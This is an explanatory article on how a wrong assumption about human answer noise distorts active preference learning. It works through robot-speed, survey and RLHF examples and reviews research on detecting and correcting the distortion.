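Suppose the household robot considers ideal speeds of 4 and 6 m/s equally likely and can ask the user to choose between 4.95 and 5.05 m/s. The user's ideal determines which speed is better, and the difference is 0.2 units of utility in either case. If the true β is 1, the user picks the speed nearer their ideal 55 per cent of the time, and the query provides an expected 0.007 bits of information. A robot that assumes β = 20 calculates a 98 per cent chance of a correct answer and an expected 0.87 bits from the same query.

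The robot then trusts the answer as much as it trusted the query. After one answer, it is 98 per cent sure of an ideal speed, when it should be only 55 per cent sure. Its log loss starts at 1 bit. The robot expects the answer to lower this by 0.87 bits, but on average the answer raises it by 1.62 bits. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls information gain "particularly fragile" because the noise model enters the calculation in two places. The noise model determines both how often the learner expects each answer and how far each answer would move its beliefs.

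A wrong β does not always change which query ranks first. Comparing 2 with 8 m/s yields almost exactly 1 bit at either value of β, so a robot that could show those speeds would choose that pair in both cases. But its lead over the narrow pair is 0.99 bits at β = 1 and only 0.13 bits at β = 20, where a small penalty for the longer recording of the slow arm could reverse the order.

### The loop over several rounds

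Suppose the robot has only two pairs of recordings to show. One is the narrow pair of speeds. The other shows a wide and a close route past the user. The user prefers one of these routes by 3 units, and the robot is 80 per cent sure that it is the wide one.

| Query | Value at β = 1 | Value at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.95 or 5.05 m/s | 0.007 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Wide or close route | 0.50 bits | 0.72 bits |

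With the right β, the robot asks about the route first. If the user chooses the wide route, asking again is still worth 0.05 bits, so the robot checks that answer before it turns to speed. With β = 20, it starts with speed. The table shows one possible run for a user whose ideal speed is 6 m/s.

| Round | Query | Answer | Robot's belief | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | 5.05 m/s | 98% sure of 6 m/s | 55% sure of 6 m/s |
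| 2 | Route | Wide | Certain of wide | 99% sure of wide |
| 3 | Speed | 4.95 m/s | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | Speed | 4.95 m/s | 98% sure of 4 m/s | 55% sure of 4 m/s |
| 5 | Speed | 4.95 m/s | 99.97% sure of 4 m/s | 60% sure of 4 m/s |

The robot never asks about the route again, because it treats that question as settled after one answer. It keeps asking about speed until one ideal is two answers ahead, which takes about four answers on average. At that point it is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

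The mistake reduces utility by much more than the 0.2 units that separated the two speeds in the query. A user whose ideal is 6 m/s loses 4 units when the robot moves at 4 m/s, so the expected loss is 1.6 units. If the robot had asked nothing and compromised on 5 m/s, the loss would have been only 1 unit. To be 95 per cent sure of the user's ideal from this pair alone, the robot would need 15 more answers favouring one ideal than the other, which would take about 136 answers on average.

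### Spending questions on coin flips

In round 3, the two speed answers cancelled out and the value of the query rose back to 0.87 bits. A robot with the right β would attribute the contradiction to noise. This robot treats it as uncertainty about the user's ideal that another answer should resolve.

Researchers call a learner noise-seeking when it favors queries with unpredictable answers. This can happen even when the model is right. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) studies classifiers that request a label whenever it is still unclear which of two labels is more likely. If the true split is exactly 50/50, no number of labels will settle the matter, so the learner can keep requesting them. The prediction also matters least in these cases, since any guess is wrong half the time.

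Zhu and Nowak prove that the waste can be serious. For any large enough budget of B labels, they construct a problem in which every learner of this kind has an expected error rate above the best possible one by at least an amount proportional to 1/B. The true probabilities in this problem follow a formula the learner is allowed to use, so the failure comes from the selection rule.

Their own algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each label. It stops asking about a case once the bounds show which label is more likely, or once both bounds are close enough to 50 per cent that further queries aren't worthwhile. If "close enough" means between 45 and 55 per cent, about 400 answers to the same query would typically be enough for the algorithm to stop when both labels are equally likely. On the problem where the other learners fail, this algorithm reaches the desired accuracy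 within the budget.

Information gain partly protects against noise-seeking because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the person. But the learner calculates that uncertainty from β. At β = 20, it subtracts only 0.13 bits for the narrow pair instead of 0.99, so most of the protection disappears.

### When β is too low

Suppose the user is careful, with a true β of 20, but the robot assumes β = 1. The user would choose correctly between 4.95 and 5.05 m/s 98 per cent of the time, yet the robot expects only 0.007 bits of information from the answer. If it only asks questions worth more than 0.01 bits, it will never ask this one. It may ask about the route a second time, although this user's first answer was reliable. Then it stops asking and compromises on 5 m/s, losing 1 unit that the question about speed would almost certainly have saved.

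Underestimating β is therefore less safe for choosing questions than for interpreting answers. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two uses in simulations where the robot could ask for comparisons, demonstrations or a decision about when to stop. In one case, comparisons had a β of 10 and demonstrations a β of 0.1, but the default was 1 for every type of feedback. Using the right β was particularly important for choosing what to ask, because the default made comparisons look much less useful than they were. In another case, the default was too high for every type, and using the right β to interpret the feedback made a significant difference.

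### How selection removes the protection of symmetry

Li and Duan showed that a passive learner with the wrong noise model can still recover the ratios between the weights if its queries are symmetric, because the distortions from mirrored queries cancel.

An active learner selects queries using its estimated weights, so it may ask only one query of a mirrored pair. Suppose someone gives speed and low fares a weight of 1 each, but the learner's current estimates are 1 and 0.5. A bus that is 1 unit better on speed and 2 units worse on fare has Δ = −1, and so does its mirror image, 2 units worse on speed and 1 unit better on fare. The learner estimates these differences as 0 and −1.5. If it favors predicted ties, it will ask the first query and skip the second. The data also depend on earlier answers. Bach notes in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* that the sampling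 distributions in active learning are usually neither independent nor identical.

Losing the symmetry does no harm if the noise model is right, but if the model is wrong, the loop can make the distortion worse. Suppose the same traveller has a β of 1 but answers one query in ten by flipping a coin, which the learner's noise model leaves out. The learner estimates each weight from queries that vary only that feature. Speeds can differ by at most 1 unit, but fares can differ by any amount, so the learner picks the fare difference that it estimates will give Δ = 2.4, the most informative value under the logistic formula.

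The coin flips produce more errors on easy queries than the formula predicts, so the learner underestimates both weights. From a large number of answers, it estimates 0.89 for speed and 0.81 for fare. Since fares seem to matter less, it widens the fare difference from 2.4 to about 3 units to get back to its target. That makes the queries easier still, and the next batch of answers gives a fare weight of 0.76. The estimate settles at 0.74. The traveller cares about speed and fares equally, but the learner rates fares 8 per cent less important than speed after the first batch and 17 per cent less important by the end.

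### Bias in simulated experiments

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) used simulations to measure this failure, which they call active learning bias. The learner predicts worse than the best version of its model could, because the questions it chose do not represent the cases it has to predict.

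The first experiment used a learner that fits a straight line to points on a curve. Points at the ends of the range provide the most information about a line's slope, but a learner that samples mostly there collects little data on how the curve behaves in the middle. Choosing points by information gain led to worse predictions than choosing them at random. When the learner's model allowed for the curve, information gain reduced the error faster than random choice, though both methods ended up equally accurate.

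The bias grew with the misspecification, which Sloman and colleagues measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true answers and the best-fitting version of the model. The learner chose the same kinds of points however wrong its model was, because the best points in linear regression do not depend on the answers. Sloman and colleagues had expected a worse model to choose worse questions, but it instead made the same unrepresentative sample more harmful.

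#### Choosing between gambles

Their preference experiment simulated people who accept or refuse gambles. Each of 200 randomly generated gambles offered a chance p of winning an amount G and otherwise a loss of L, and refusing meant no change. The learner assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of the gamble is

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α,

and the probability of accepting follows the logistic formula, with V as the utility difference and β = 1. It had to estimate only α, which it initially considered equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

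When the simulated people followed this formula, choosing gambles by information gain worked faster than choosing them at random, and both methods came close to the accuracy of the true model. In the misspecified version, people followed cumulative prospect theory:

V = π(p)G^α − π(1 − p)ΛL^α, with π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

Here Λ, between 1 and 2, makes losses count for more than gains, and π distorts the probabilities. These values were chosen so that no α could reproduce the behavior.

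For example, suppose someone with α = γ = 1 and Λ = 1.5 can win or lose $10 with equal probability. They value the gamble at −2.5 and accept it 8 per cent of the time. Under the learner's formula, the gamble is worth zero and the predicted chance of acceptance is 50 per cent whatever α is. The gamble therefore has no information gain, and the learner has no reason to ask about it. A researcher checking the answers would not see that this person usually refuses it.

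Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each and tested the predictions on all 200 gambles. With the wrong model, choosing questions by information gain led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. The bias was generally larger when the model was more misspecified, though this relationship was weaker than in the linear case.

They then repeated the experiment with a learner that assumed β = 0.1, although the true value was still 1. The bias disappeared. In a separate classification task, assuming more noise reduced the bias without eliminating it.

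This supports assuming too much noise rather than too little, but it does not show that the learner estimated preferences more accurately. The researchers scored predictions by their log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a learner can improve its score just by being less confident. In the linear case, the bias also disappeared when the assumed noise was ten times as high, and almost all of the improvement remained when the researchers kept the less cautious learner's questions. With plenty of data, the assumed noise hardly affects the fitted line. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from more cautious predictions, and a robot acting on the same estimated weights would behave much as before.

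### Choosing questions by estimated weights

Market researchers ran into a related problem in adaptive conjoint analysis, a widely used survey method that estimates how much each feature of a product is worth to a person. Respondents rate how strongly they prefer one product to another, and the software picks pairs that are nearly equal by its current estimates. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that choosing pairs this way makes the estimated weights too large and inflates small weights proportionally more than large ones.

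For example, suppose a handle on a bag is worth 12 to someone and a logo is worth 10. The first question compares a bag with only the handle to one with only the logo. The true difference is 2, but the rating is either 4 too high or 4 too low, so the answer is 6 or −2.

- If it is 6, the logo seems to be worth less, so the most balanced next question compares having the logo with not having it. An accurate answer gives 10 for the logo and therefore 16 for the handle.
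- If it is −2, the next question is about the handle. An accurate answer gives 12 for the handle and 14 for the logo.

The average estimates are 14 for the handle and 12 for the logo. Both are 2 units too high, an error of 17 per cent for the handle and 20 per cent for the logo.

Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. The pair that looks most balanced tends to be one whose estimated difference is too small, so the answer is larger than predicted and raises the estimates. When they kept the same questions but simulated new errors in the answers, the bias disappeared.

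#### The size of the bias

In a simulated survey about laptop bags with ten features, the true weights ran from 10 to 100. After 20 questions, the estimate of the smallest weight was 18 per cent too high and that of the largest was 12 per cent too high. Most of this inflation cancels when a company compares features. But price had one of the smaller weights, so its estimate was inflated more than most, and the estimates of what people would pay were too low for every feature except the handle. The most valuable feature was worth $150 to them but appeared to be worth $142. If adding it cost $145, the company would wrongly leave it out.

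A survey of real people produced much larger differences. Estimated weights were 42 per cent higher on average for the 80 people who answered adaptive questions than for the 88 who answered questions from a fixed design. The first group seemed willing to pay $27.91 for a handle, and the second $15.54. The two groups were different people, however, and smaller weights were not significantly more inflated than large ones, so the winner's curse may explain only part of the gap.

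The error can also go in the opposite direction. When simulated respondents differed in their preferences and the analysis pooled their answers, the average weights were 41 per cent too low. The software asks people directly about the features that matter least to them, so the pooled data contain too many low values.

Hauser and Toubia consider the practical effects of the bias modest, because it is no larger than the ordinary error in people's ratings. But balanced questions brought little benefit to offset the bias. In simulation they were 26.5 per cent less efficient than a fixed design, and the real ratings contained 16 per cent more error. When people choose between two options, a near tie is informative because the answer is hard to predict. A rating measures how strongly they prefer one option, and that measurement is no more precise when the preference is close to zero.

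#### Whether the analysis can ignore the selection

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* replied that a Bayesian analysis does not need to correct for adaptive questions. The software chooses each question based on earlier answers, which the analyst can see. Given those answers, the choice of question gives no further information about the person's weights, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule.

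Both findings can be true. Over many repetitions with the same person, the average estimate can be too high. A Bayesian learner's beliefs can still be accurate on average across all the people it might meet, provided that its prior describes those people, its noise model is right and it uses every answer that influenced the questions. A learner with the wrong β has the wrong noise model, so its beliefs may be inaccurate even when averaged across people.

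### When active selection did no harm

Hauser and Toubia found no such bias in a method that adapts choice questions instead of rating questions, and it was 3 per cent more efficient than fixed questions. *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) shows that a standard active learning method remains justified when the model is only slightly wrong, though this condition is often too restrictive in practice.

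Unrepresentative questions can even help. Tang, Sloman and Kaski split a learner's squared prediction error into three parts: the square of the error in the best version of its model, the square of the error from estimating that version with limited data, and twice the product of the two errors. Suppose the best version predicts a value 2 units too high. If the estimate is 1 unit below that prediction, the squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. If it is 1 unit above, the squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. In two of their three experiments, a selection rule that favors errors that offset each other produced the best predictions and the least representative data. Most learners would get such an offset only by luck, because ordinary information gain has no term that favors it.

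In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two active learners with random selection, using simulated people who chose between two abstract cases, each with 3 to 15 numerical features. One learner selected pairs by information gain, and the other selected the pair it currently estimated to be closest to a tie. When the simulated people made more errors on close pairs, information gain remained more accurate than random selection even at high noise levels, while the near-tie rule lost its advantage.

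Neither active learner did better than random selection in most tests where people's weights varied from one question to the next. This variation makes answers noisier when the options are further apart, which a constant β does not allow for. When people used if-then rules instead of a weighted sum, information gain did slightly better than random selection with many features. With few features, both active learners did about as well as random selection or worse. In these tests, a wrong model more often removed the benefit of active learning than made it seriously harmful.

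*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) directly tested the effect of errors in β. Its learner uses D-optimal design to choose which chatbot conversations to ask about and which person to ask. In one simulation, people's true values of β averaged 1, and the researchers added random errors that raised the average to 1.5, 2 or 2.5. The learner's performance stayed stable. But they added the errors only to the rule that selects conversations and people, so the test covers only one of the two uses of β. It also includes no underestimates, and no error close to the twentyfold one that made the narrow pair of speeds look worth asking about.

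## Measuring human noise and correcting for it

In the third round, the user contradicted their first answer about speed, which was evidence that the robot's assumed β of 20 was too high. Two answers to the same query should agree 96 per cent of the time at β = 20, but only about half the time at the user's true β of 1. The robot could not adjust β in response because the value was fixed, but a designer can ask some queries twice and compare the answers.

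### Asking the same query twice

Two answers to a two-way query agree if both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right with probability p each time and the two answers are independent, the share that agree is

A = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

| Agreement | Implied accuracy | Typical error in the accuracy with 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 90% | 2 points |
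| 68% | 80% | 4 points |
| 53% | 62% | 10 points |

Near ties need the most repeats, because agreement there barely changes with accuracy. With 100 repeats and a true accuracy of 62 per cent, there is about a one-in-four chance that fewer than half of the answers will agree, and the formula then has no solution. Reducing the typical error in the accuracy estimate to 5 percentage points takes more than 400 repeats.

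Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, ran new versions of eight published surveys about choices such as political candidates and housing developments. People answered five queries and then the first one again, which made the survey a fifth longer. Their two answers to that query agreed 73 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the survey. Agreement of 75 per cent implies that about 15 per cent of answers are errors.

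The researchers correct for this error rate, e, by dividing a feature's estimated effect on people's choices by 1 − 2e. With an error rate of 15 per cent, an estimated 7-point change in choice share becomes 10 points after correction. A learner that uses the logistic formula should not add this correction, because its noise model already allows for errors.

The repeated query switched the left and right options, because otherwise someone who always picked the left one would have looked perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes the same precaution for ratings of pairs of chatbot responses, along with a long delay and attention checks that used pairs of identical responses.

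The delay matters because the formula overstates accuracy if people remember their first answer. Suppose someone is right 62 per cent of the time but repeats their first answer from memory on 30 per cent of the queries. Agreement between their first and second answers rises from 53 to 67 per cent, so the formula gives an accuracy of 79 per cent. None of the 9,472 people surveyed by Clayton and colleagues reported noticing a repeated query, even when they explained their choices in their own words. But people can recognise a query without mentioning it, and a video of a robot arm may be easier to remember than a table of randomly combined features.

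*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. This rose to 74 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better", though chance could explain the difference in such a small sample. A switch to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so the formula for two-way answers applies only roughly. The researchers trained their model on only the 291 of 821 judgments that were "much better". This probably made the data more consistent, but it removed most of the close comparisons.

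Pooling near ties with easy queries also makes people look more accurate than they are. If they are right 62 per cent of the time on half the queries and 95 per cent on the other half, their average accuracy is 78.5 per cent, but the estimate from pooled agreement is 83 per cent. It is therefore better to repeat the two kinds of query in separate groups.

Clayton and colleagues found no systematic relation between agreement and how different the options were, which seems to conflict with the betting and line experiments. But they varied how much the options' features differed, and two housing developments with very different features can be equally attractive. In another of their surveys, where people relied heavily on party to choose between candidates, agreement within a session fell when both candidates belonged to the same party, as the logistic formula would predict.

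Repeating a question cannot reveal a mistake that someone makes every time. A lawyer who always chooses the longer document will give the same answer each time, whether they use length as a shortcut or value it for its own sake.

### Comparing predictions with answers

A designer also needs to check the model's calibration, meaning whether it expects the right amount of noise on each query. As in the betting experiment, the check has to use answers that weren't used to fit the model. The designer can group these queries by the predicted probability of the likelier answer, then compare that probability with how often people gave that answer.

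The table shows what the designer would find after collecting many answers if the weights were right but the noise model was wrong. The learner assumes β = 1 and no lapses.

| Predicted share | True β is 0.5 | One answer in ten is a coin flip | Differences below 1 go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| 75% | 63% | 73% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 98% | 88% | 93% | 98% |

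Lapses hardly affect the near ties, but they more than triple the errors on the easiest pairs. In 200 of those pairs, the designer would expect 4 errors and find about 14. Unnoticed differences affect only the near ties, where their effect is much harder to detect. Distinguishing 55 from 50 per cent takes about a thousand answers by Lee's formula for the number of votes.

An active learner may ask few easy questions, so the designer has to include some deliberately. Once the check is complete, the designer can also use the answers to these questions in the final estimate of the weights.

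Errors can cancel within a group. If people give the predicted answer to 90 per cent of the speed queries and 60 per cent of the fare queries, a model that predicts 75 per cent for both will look calibrated. Grouping the queries by feature as well would reveal the errors.

A well-calibrated model may still lack an important feature. Suppose it predicts a 60/40 split and the answers do split 60/40. If the split comes from noise, repeated answers to the same question should agree 52 per cent of the time. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, people probably have reasons that the model's features don't capture. Neither calibration nor repeated questions can detect a shortcut that people use consistently and the model has learned to predict.

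### Estimating the noise along with the weights

If the noise model turns out to be wrong, the learner can estimate its parameters from the same answers as the weights. Let ℓ be the lapse rate and suppose that people who lapse pick one of three answers at random. Then

P(answer) = (1 − ℓ) · T(answer) + ℓ/3,

where T is the probability under the threshold model, which depends on w, β and the threshold δ. Bayes' rule updates the learner's beliefs about all four together.

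The designer still has to fix the scale of utility, for example by setting the weight vector's length to 1, as Bıyık and colleagues did for their simulated users. The learner can then estimate β, δ and the lapse rate freely.

The learner also needs a mixture of near ties and easy queries to estimate β and ℓ separately. In a two-way choice, the curve relating Δ to choice probability has slope (1 − ℓ)β/4 at a tie. Someone with β = 1 who lapses 20 per cent of the time therefore looks almost the same on near ties as someone with β = 0.8 who never lapses. At Δ = 4, the first person errs 11 per cent of the time and the second 4 per cent.

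#### Choosing queries when the noise is unknown

Bıyık and colleagues write ν for all the unknown noise parameters. To look for information about w alone, they propose the score

E_ν[H(answer | ν) − E_w H(answer | w, ν)],

where the inner average is over the weights that are plausible given ν. This is ordinary information gain, calculated as if the learner knew ν and then averaged over the values that ν might have.

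The score doesn't count information about the noise itself, but it can overstate how much an answer reveals about the weights. Suppose the robot considers two ideal speeds equally likely, and considers it equally likely that the user answers correctly 95 or 55 per cent of the time. The score is then the average of 0.71 and 0.01 bits, or 0.36 bits. But the robot can only treat the answer as 75 per cent reliable, so the answer provides 0.19 bits. To get the lower figure, the robot would have to average the answer probabilities over ν before calculating the entropies.

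The score also takes much more computation, because the learner needs a separate sample of weights for every sampled ν. With 100 samples of each, that means 10,000 sets of weights. Bıyık and colleagues therefore used a cheaper version in their simulations with an unknown δ, which measures information about w and ν together:

H(answer) − E_{w,ν} H(answer | w, ν).

This exceeds the first score by the information that the answer provides about ν on its own. Using it may therefore mean choosing an easy question to learn how often the person lapses, when a different question would reveal more about their preferences.

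#### The cost of calibration

Estimating the noise from ordinary answers needs no separate queries, but the extra parameters make the estimated weights less certain. The learner can instead begin with questions for which it knows the reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did, which required 20 extra answers. They acknowledge that it can be difficult to make someone adopt a given reward, and people may also answer more or less carefully under it than under their own preferences.

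A value of β fitted to one reward may not suit another. In experiments with simulated demonstrations, the fitted β was similar across rewards for short-sighted simulated people but varied much more for optimistic ones. Joint estimation also corrects only for the kinds of noise included in the model. If a person favors the left-hand option and the model has no parameter for that, the habit will affect the estimates of the weights or of general noise.

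### Giving some answers less weight

Using a separate β for each person is more flexible than using one for everybody, but it still assumes that all of a person's answers are equally reliable. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) describes a survey in which people choose appropriate actions for a robot. The survey repeats the same 20 scenes for every participant and gives more weight to people who answer consistently. The repeats require 20 extra answers per person, and the weighting also favors people who consistently follow a habit.

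Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability b that the chosen option reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b))).

The threshold θ is the value of b at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, β is 0.98 when b is 0.1 and 0.02 when b is 0.9.

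One example is a well-known question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method lowers β only for people who choose the biased option and keeps it high for the rest, so the learner does not discard every answer to a difficult question.

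#### Results with simulated bias

Horter and colleagues' main test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They paired a correct option with a biased one and simulated labels that favored the biased option three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | About 1.7% |
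| β set separately for each answer | 67.6% |

The researchers tried four fixed values of β, from 0.1 to 1, and all failed, as expected from the logistic formula. A constant β changes the size of the learned reward difference, but the option favored by most labels still gets the higher reward. With separate values of β, one correct label outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times as high as theirs.

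The method depends on the language model judging bias correctly. For the 21 biases that the model recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point. The method needs no extra comparisons from people, but Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in all, to correct cases where the model systematically picked the wrong option.

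These results probably overstate how much the method would help preference learning. Every question had one correct and one biased option, so a judge that could identify the biased option had already found the right answer. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the judge's knowledge rather than from better use of the human labels. In preference learning, there may be no correct choice between two chatbot answers or two bus services. If the judge mistakes an unusual preference for a bias, the learner will ignore the answers that reveal that preference. If the judge shares people's bias, their mistakes will still get a high β.

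### Choosing queries that depend less on the model

When a designer cannot identify what is wrong with the noise model, the simplest precaution is to assume more noise than expected. In earlier simulations, this reduced active learning bias, mainly by making predictions more cautious. However, it can require extra queries. Suppose a robot stops asking when it is 95 per cent sure which of two speeds is ideal. If the user is right 95 per cent of the time and the robot assumes this rate, one answer is enough. If the robot assumes 75 per cent, one speed must lead by three answers, which takes 3.3 answers on average. Assuming more noise also doesn't correct a consistent bias.

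As another precaution, the designer can choose some queries at random. The robot with β = 20 never returned to the question about its route, but a random query might have raised it again. If a random query provides half as much information as a selected one, replacing one query in five reduces the total information by 10 per cent. The random queries can also serve as the calibration check. They let the designer compare weights estimated from random queries with those estimated from selected ones, although a small random sample will reveal only large discrepancies. The comparison will not reveal a bias that affects both sets of answers equally.

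#### R-IDeA

Tang and colleagues developed a selection rule specifically for learners with the wrong model. They call it R-IDeA, for representative, informative and de-amplifying, and its score is a product of three terms:

information gain × (1 − λ · M₁/M₀) × S(|f − g| − τ).

The middle term raises a candidate query's score if adding it would make the set of queries asked so far more representative of those the learner will have to predict. M₀ measures how much the two sets differ before the candidate is added, M₁ measures how much they differ afterward, and λ controls how much this term matters.

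The last term is meant to favor questions where the learner's current estimate adds to the error of the best version of its model, because an answer there could reduce that added error. The best version is unknown, so the learner trains a second model to fit the same answers while disagreeing with the first. In the formula, f and g are the two models' predictions, S is the logistic function, and τ sets the target level of disagreement.

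However, the size of a disagreement does not show whether the errors add up. Suppose the true value is 0 and the best version of the model predicts 1. Estimates of 11 and −9 are both 10 away from that prediction, but only 11 errs in the same direction. Tang and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough disagreement guarantees that the errors add up, but the proof does not account for cases like −9. The term may help simply because it favors questions on which two plausible models disagree.

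They compared R-IDeA with random selection, ordinary information gain and a version of R-IDeA without the last term. The learners had to fit a straight line to a curve, locate two sound sources from the strength of their signals, or choose when to take blood samples to predict a drug's concentration. Each learner had the wrong model, and R-IDeA gave the most accurate predictions on all three problems. When the learner in the first problem had the right model, all the methods ended up with similar errors.

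R-IDeA requires no extra queries, but the designer must know what kinds of queries the learner will face later and choose suitable values of λ and τ. With a more curved line and λ = 0.25, it did worse than random selection. It still calculates information gain from the assumed noise model, so it remains vulnerable to a wrong β. None of the three experiments involved human preferences.
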